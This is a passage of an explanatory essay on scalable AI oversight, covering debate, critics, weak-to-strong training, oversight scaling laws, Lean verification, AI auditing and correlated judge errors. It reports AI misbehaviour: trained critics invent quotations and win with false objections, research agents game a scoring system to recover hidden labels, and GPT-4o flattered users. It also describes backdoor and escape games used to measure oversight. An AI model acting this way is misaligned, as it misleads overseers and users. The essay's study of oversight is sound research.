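In a simpler method, one model writes an answer, a second writes a single critique supporting or disputing it with reasons, and the judge decides whether to accept the answer. If the critique includes an input that makes a program fail, the judge can check that case without understanding the whole program. Earlier studies by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

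Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested how much of debate's benefit comes from the first critique. They paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three pairings. It raised scores there by about 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and the judges endorsed fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

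The critic had no effect in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the criticism instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues suggest that critiques help only when the critic classifies answers more accurately than the judge and the judge tests the criticism. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, as they acknowledge, but it is sensible to check both conditions before using a critic. A human reviewer with no time to test the criticism could make the same mistake as the weak AI judges.

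Even a careful reviewer can get a check wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore separates how often a check would pass a false claim when done correctly from how often a person does it incorrectly. If those rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim passes one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. The 2.7% figure is far too low if the reviewer misunderstands the subject, because the same misunderstanding could spoil all three checks.

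Another alternative keeps both advisers but makes them cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has them narrow their disagreement to simpler questions that the judge can check, and reports better results than debate when the judge is much weaker. But if both advisers make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to narrow.

### Training the critic too

The experiments above used models that had already been trained. Debate was meant to be used during training, when models learn from the judge's decisions and have many chances to discover what misleads the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this use of debate in 2026 with their mathematics problems.

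The researchers used one model both as a solver, which wrote a solution, and as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, then judged the exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the solution, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training adjusted the model to increase its reward in both roles. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

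| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on known answers. The gain was small, at two percentage points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling as training continued. That stability matters more in practice, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

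In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded more for winning. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts, so further rounds may be more useful in training than they were for Elasky's finished models.

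A similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues was less encouraging. Their solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, because the model and judge could do most of them before training. That explanation is plausible but untested, so adding a critic may not keep a judge reliable.

### Weak teachers and strong students

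Weak-to-strong training asks whether a strong model can learn to do better than the flawed supervision it receives. Small AI models stand in for the human supervisors. The experiment works as follows:

1. Researchers train a weak model on correct answers.
2. The weak model labels new examples, making some mistakes.
3. A stronger model learns from those labels.
4. Researchers compare it with a copy of the strong model that learned from correct labels.

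The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the strong model, for a score of 0.6. A score of 0 means that the student only matched its teacher.

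A student model can outperform its weaker teacher because it may have already learned much about the task. The teacher's weak labels indicate what people want, and applying what it has already learned may be easier for the student than reproducing the teacher's scattered mistakes. Burns and colleagues introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where GPT-4 learned from a model at about the level of GPT-2 and approached the performance of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. But a student that trains too long on weak labels can learn the errors too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance and concludes that they depend mainly on the quality of the teacher and on what the training rewards.

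In 2026, Anthropic gave this research problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents working in parallel for five days recovered 0.97 and cost about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another promising one worked only on mathematics. When the team adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was half a point, and Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* reports that it was not statistically significant. The score of 0.97 may be somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring system as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best.

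Some agents exploited the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change a single prediction, resubmit the whole set and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label for that example. In the programming task, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. The researchers caught these tricks, but the problem had an answer key and a precise score. Similar tricks in open-ended research would be much harder to recognise.

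### As the gap widens

A method that works for a slightly weaker supervisor may fail for a much weaker one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly this happens. They had AI models of different abilities play four games between an overseer and an opponent, then fitted lines relating success in each game to a model's general Elo rating. Elo ratings measure relative strength and come from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 9%.

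Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of overseers, each checking a model only slightly stronger than itself. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Three checks that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. The table shows their estimates for a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
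|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

At that gap, debate was hardly better than guessing. Elasky and colleagues mention that it had the highest success rate of the four, but this is misleading because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

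These percentages are projections from fitted lines, not forecasts for real systems. The opponents misbehaved because they were instructed to, and the escape game was a text adventure, which is very different from a real escape. The differences between games are more informative. In the debates, more capable judges did better, but debaters gained little from being stronger. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models were better at making malicious changes that still worked. An overseer's chances therefore depend on the task as well as on the gap in ability.

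### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people sometimes don't have to judge an AI's argument themselves. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check every step. The program applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and persuasive language doesn't affect the result.

The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that few computer science theorems had been formalized in Lean, probably because the formal proofs would be far longer than the ones people write. Length matters much less when an AI writes the proof and a program checks it.

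People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that a fast algorithm exists for a hard problem. If the formal definition of an algorithm accidentally allowed algorithms to look up the answer in one step, Lean would accept a valid but useless proof. A reader therefore has to check the definitions, the theorem and any assumptions, but not the thousands of lines of proof that connect them.

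In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a geometric conjecture by Paul Erdős, and the company Logical Intelligence soon had an AI translate the argument into Lean. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician describes reading the translation with a colleague. It proved that a deep theorem of number theory implies the counterexample, but Lean had not checked the theorem itself. Someone who heard only that the result was "verified in Lean" could easily have missed this.

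Good documentation makes this kind of reading practical. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists its twelve main statements and the axioms each one uses, so a person can check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. At the time, only AI agents had reviewed the translation.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Programmers can prove that some software meets a formal specification, but somebody has to write the specification. Ordinary tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Nobody can write a formal specification of wise legal advice or a fair summary for a program to check against.

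### The need for known answers

Experiments on sandwiching, debate, critiques and weak-to-strong training all score the methods against an answer key, but people need these methods most when there isn't one. AI surrogates for patients have the same problem. Kenton and colleagues came closer to real conditions by keeping the key out of training, but they still needed it to know that the critic had helped.

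Tasks with answer keys also tend to be short and to have one right answer. An overseer may instead have to decide whether a research plan is worth pursuing, or whether a long report has left out something important. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one in such cases. Two debaters could both be partly right, and a critic could always find something to object to.

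Experts let researchers use questions that the researchers could not grade themselves, but only questions that the experts can answer. A sandwiching experiment can show that non-experts with a good method reach the same answers as doctors, but not that doctors using that method would be right about something no doctor knows. Researchers can test whether the method keeps working on progressively harder questions, but they have to assume that the trend continues beyond the hardest questions they can grade.

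Some questions that nobody can answer now will be answered later, such as whether a forecast comes true or whether another laboratory can repeat an experiment. Researchers could use these questions to test debate or critiques by recording the judges' decisions before the result is known and scoring them afterwards. This would not work for decisions where the first visible error does serious harm, or for questions that never get a clear answer.

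## Which lessons carry over to the oversight of AI

Researchers who work with animals and patients can rarely check their conclusions against a known right answer, so they have found other ways to avoid fooling themselves. They test whether a signal changes when a fact that should affect it changes, and they keep whoever speaks for the user separate from whoever profits. They also give refusals more weight than approvals, and compare approval with a measure that the approver does not control. Researchers and companies have tried some version of each method with AI.

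### Test the signal against a known fact

Horses' requests for blankets were convincing because they changed with the weather. People overseeing AI can run a similar test by planting something they know about, usually an error, and checking whether the signal they rely on changes in response.

Dissanayake and colleagues hid defects in AI-written code and asked programmers to rate their confidence. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was almost as high as when they caught the defect. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. A manager might therefore learn more by asking "Did you check this more carefully than usual?" than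 "Are you sure?" But people who find a defect then have to fix it, so some of the extra thoroughness may have come after the discovery.

Planted errors can also test AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text. The best of 11 AI set-ups caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions, such as removing a statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found a wider spread. On machine-learning papers, two reviewers that developers had tuned for that field caught 1.7% and 2.8% of the planted errors, while the two best systems caught 77% and 81%. However, planted errors may differ from real ones, and Litvak did not measure how often the systems flagged something correct as an error.

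Researchers can also plant a known "thought" in an AI model and ask whether the model notices it, which is impossible with a dog. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded, for example, a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activity for a control text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activity during a new conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey counts a self-report as "grounded" only if it would change when the internal state changed, which is what the weather test checked in horses.

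*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) raises the possibility that such models only detect that something is odd, because they cannot reliably tell a change to their internal state from a change to their input. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore varied the position of the planted state and tested whether the model's reports followed it. Even if the reports are genuine, with a detection rate of 20%, a model's failure to report a problem is very weak evidence that it has none.

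### Separate the judge from whoever gains

An AI company is a poor judge of its own safety for a reason similar to why an owner who wants a pet tracker to work is a poor judge of whether the dog minds it. In AI oversight, an outside auditor plays the role of the independent proxy. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

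An auditor hired by the company it audits may lose the contract by being strict. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the White House agreement needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. The risk is real, though the writer would benefit from such rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and a waiting period before staff move between the two. It also notes that many experts own shares in AI companies, so excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors.

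An evaluator with no financial stake in a model can still make the same mistakes as the model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as right.

### Give refusals more weight than approvals

A dog that earns treats during a session has a reason to stay, so leaving is better evidence of what it wants than staying. Similarly, people who supervise AI have a reason to approve its actions, because approval lets them get on with their work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval of an agent's actions may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, someone who stops an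 agent from deleting one file may not want it to delete any.

OpenAI learned this lesson in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Some expert testers had said that the new version "felt" slightly off, but automated tests and a small trial with users looked good, so the company released it. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) called the launch a mistake and promised to block future launches over such doubts even when user trials look good. This gives testers' objections much more force, although OpenAI still decides which ones justify blocking a launch.

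A user's refusal, such as a thumbs-down, becomes less informative once developers train on it, because a model can avoid one either by being right or by telling people what they want to hear. One OpenAI model update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI wrote that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but it also thought the ratings had probably made the model more agreeable.

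### Compare approval with an independent measure

Owners of arthritic dogs often reported improvements that a force plate did not confirm. Programmers can use hidden tests to make a similar check on code that appears to work. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had AI models write many programs for each task, selected those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and ran these on a larger set of tests. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the first set and fail the second. The researchers would have missed this if they had judged the programs with the same tests they used to select them.

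Personal advice has no hidden test, but researchers can compare users' ratings with other evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

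Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users appeared to have judged or acted against their own values. Many users in the second group expressed regret. The ratings therefore reflected only the harm that people had noticed. The AI classifiers make mistakes, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The first two authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the company had control over this measure even though the users did not.

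### Overseers can ask for help

Unlike horses, people who supervise AI can ask what a result means, run another test or call a colleague. They can also learn from an explanation of what they missed. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Advanced programmers caught 57% overall and beginners 17%, so a beginner would have had good reason to ask for help.

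More information does not always help overseers catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people who read a detailed list of an agent's steps still missed small but important errors. The list gave them useful context but could also make them trust the agent too much.

### Helpers that make the same mistakes

An overseer can also ask several AI systems to check the work, but their agreement may mean less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families answer questions about how sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

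effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Kohli's panel scored within a fraction of a point of its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimated that 21 judge set-ups were worth only about 2.6 votes, though that panel still beat every individual judge. Panels can therefore help, but far less than the number of judges suggests. Using a different kind of AI may not solve the problem either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built differently.

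A second AI check adds less protection if it tends to miss the same harmful designs as the first. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 product designs are harmful, and each design must pass two AI checks. Check A misses 30% of the harmful designs and check B misses 40%. If their errors are independent, 12% of the harmful designs (0.3 × 0.4) will pass both checks, or 2.4 on average. If B misses every harmful design that A misses, six will pass, the same number as with A alone.

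Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share that both miss:

missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In this formula, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the errors. With one of their methods, Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the invented example, about 4.0 harmful designs would get past two checks from the same family and about 3.6 would get past two from different families, so choosing a second check from another family would stop less than half a design more. Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit from pairing models from different families, which cut shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with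 the same method and slightly increased them with another.

Now suppose the company uses only check A and resubmits each rejected harmful design without improving it. If A's errors are independent between tries, the number of harmful designs that pass rises quickly.

| Tries allowed | Harmful designs that pass, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 16.6 |

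The last figure is 20 × (1 − 0.7⁵). If A also passes all 80 safe designs, the harmful share of approved designs rises from 7% to 17%, although A is as accurate as before. The share rises because one pass is enough for approval, however many times A rejects the design. If each design had to pass at least three of five runs, only about 3.3 harmful ones would be approved.

A majority vote helps only if the errors are independent, as with repeated yes-or-no questions to a patient. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that repeated agreement cannot show that an AI judge is reliable.

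When the aim is to find errors, it may be better to collect objections than to count votes. In Litvak's experiment, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but 93 were caught by at least one system. Someone would still have to sort the real problems from the false alarms.

Retries also cause trouble when each attempt starts from scratch. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of tries was often below ten, even if computing were free, because later successes were more likely to be wrong programs that happened to pass the tests. For some weak models, it was best not to try at all if a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good.

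Training increases the risk that an AI system will satisfy its judge without doing the task well, because developers adjust the model towards whatever the judge accepted. A blanket does not change when a horse rejects it, nor does a barn adapt to make its cows look rested to an inspector. Manufacturers redesign products to please buyers, but an AI system can go through thousands of attempts in a single training run. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one check out of training, and by requiring anyone with rejected work to explain what has changed before resubmitting it.

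### Systems that change what people want

Giving a mink a pool may create a desire to swim. AI systems can influence people's desires more directly, through conversation and recommendations. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should stop treating human preferences as a fixed target. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and deeper values, all of which can change. They think developers should ask whether a person would endorse those changes on reflection, and whether the system caused them without manipulation.

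A system that has changed someone's values may also have changed what that person would endorse. Users could write down beforehand what they hope to get from a system and what would make them stop using it, then compare this with what they say months later. A difference would be a reason to look more closely, but not proof of manipulation, since people also change their minds for good reasons. Kanwal and Tran warn that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences, so this record would be imperfect.

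### Should AI be like a carer?

Some writers compare AI directly with a carer. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, argues that training methods have moved towards something like care. Developers who specify a reward act like managers setting targets. A system that infers people's goals by watching them is more like an apprentice, and can adopt those goals as its own. Training on human ratings adds a kind of focus group, whose members may not share a particular user's values.

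Christian also describes parts of good care that are missing, such as helping people to need less care and to look after one another. Good carers also sometimes say no, whereas a system that simply adopted a compulsive gambler's apparent goals would help the gambler to keep betting. Christian suggests several possible grounds for refusing, including the person's future wishes, their higher goals and a more objective idea of their well-being. Choosing between them is much like a proxy's choice between substituted judgement and best interests, and it is no easier for an AI system. Most adults who use AI can make their own decisions, so the case for overruling them is weaker than for a toddler.

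The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts", so that it protects humans as a mother protects her baby (Fortune, 2025). According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he considers a baby's control over its mother the only available model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Futurism calls the theory strange, and TechCentral.ie objects that the metaphor is sexist and brings in assumptions about care and self-sacrifice.

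TechCentral.ie also quotes Hinton as saying "you can't fire your mother". That is a serious drawback for oversight, because people who cannot dismiss a system have lost their most important way of refusing it.

A related debate concerns AI that will make decisions affecting animals. A 2026 newsletter post from Anima International, an animal protection organisation, discusses what such AI should be aligned to. Developers could give it a broad value such as compassion, or a specific goal such as replacing all animal farming with cultivated meat. Its author favours broad values and would leave many harder questions to future AI, but is unsure where to draw the line. The author is 98% confident that AI should treat animals as sentient, but only 85% confident that it should aim to reduce suffering and increase happiness. Comparing species is even harder, and one colleague's estimate of a human's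 capacity for welfare ranges from equal to a chicken's to about 100,000 times as great.

People mainly disagree about whether greater intelligence leads to better moral judgement. Building today's views into AI could do great harm if it does, but if it doesn't, people have little reason to trust an AI's moral conclusions over their own. The author doubts that intelligence is enough for good moral judgement, partly because intelligent people once concluded that babies did not feel pain.

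That history also shows that broad values are not enough, since many of the doctors who made that mistake presumably cared about the babies. A compassionate AI running a chicken farm would still have to find out what hens want, and might start by letting them choose between wire and litter floors.
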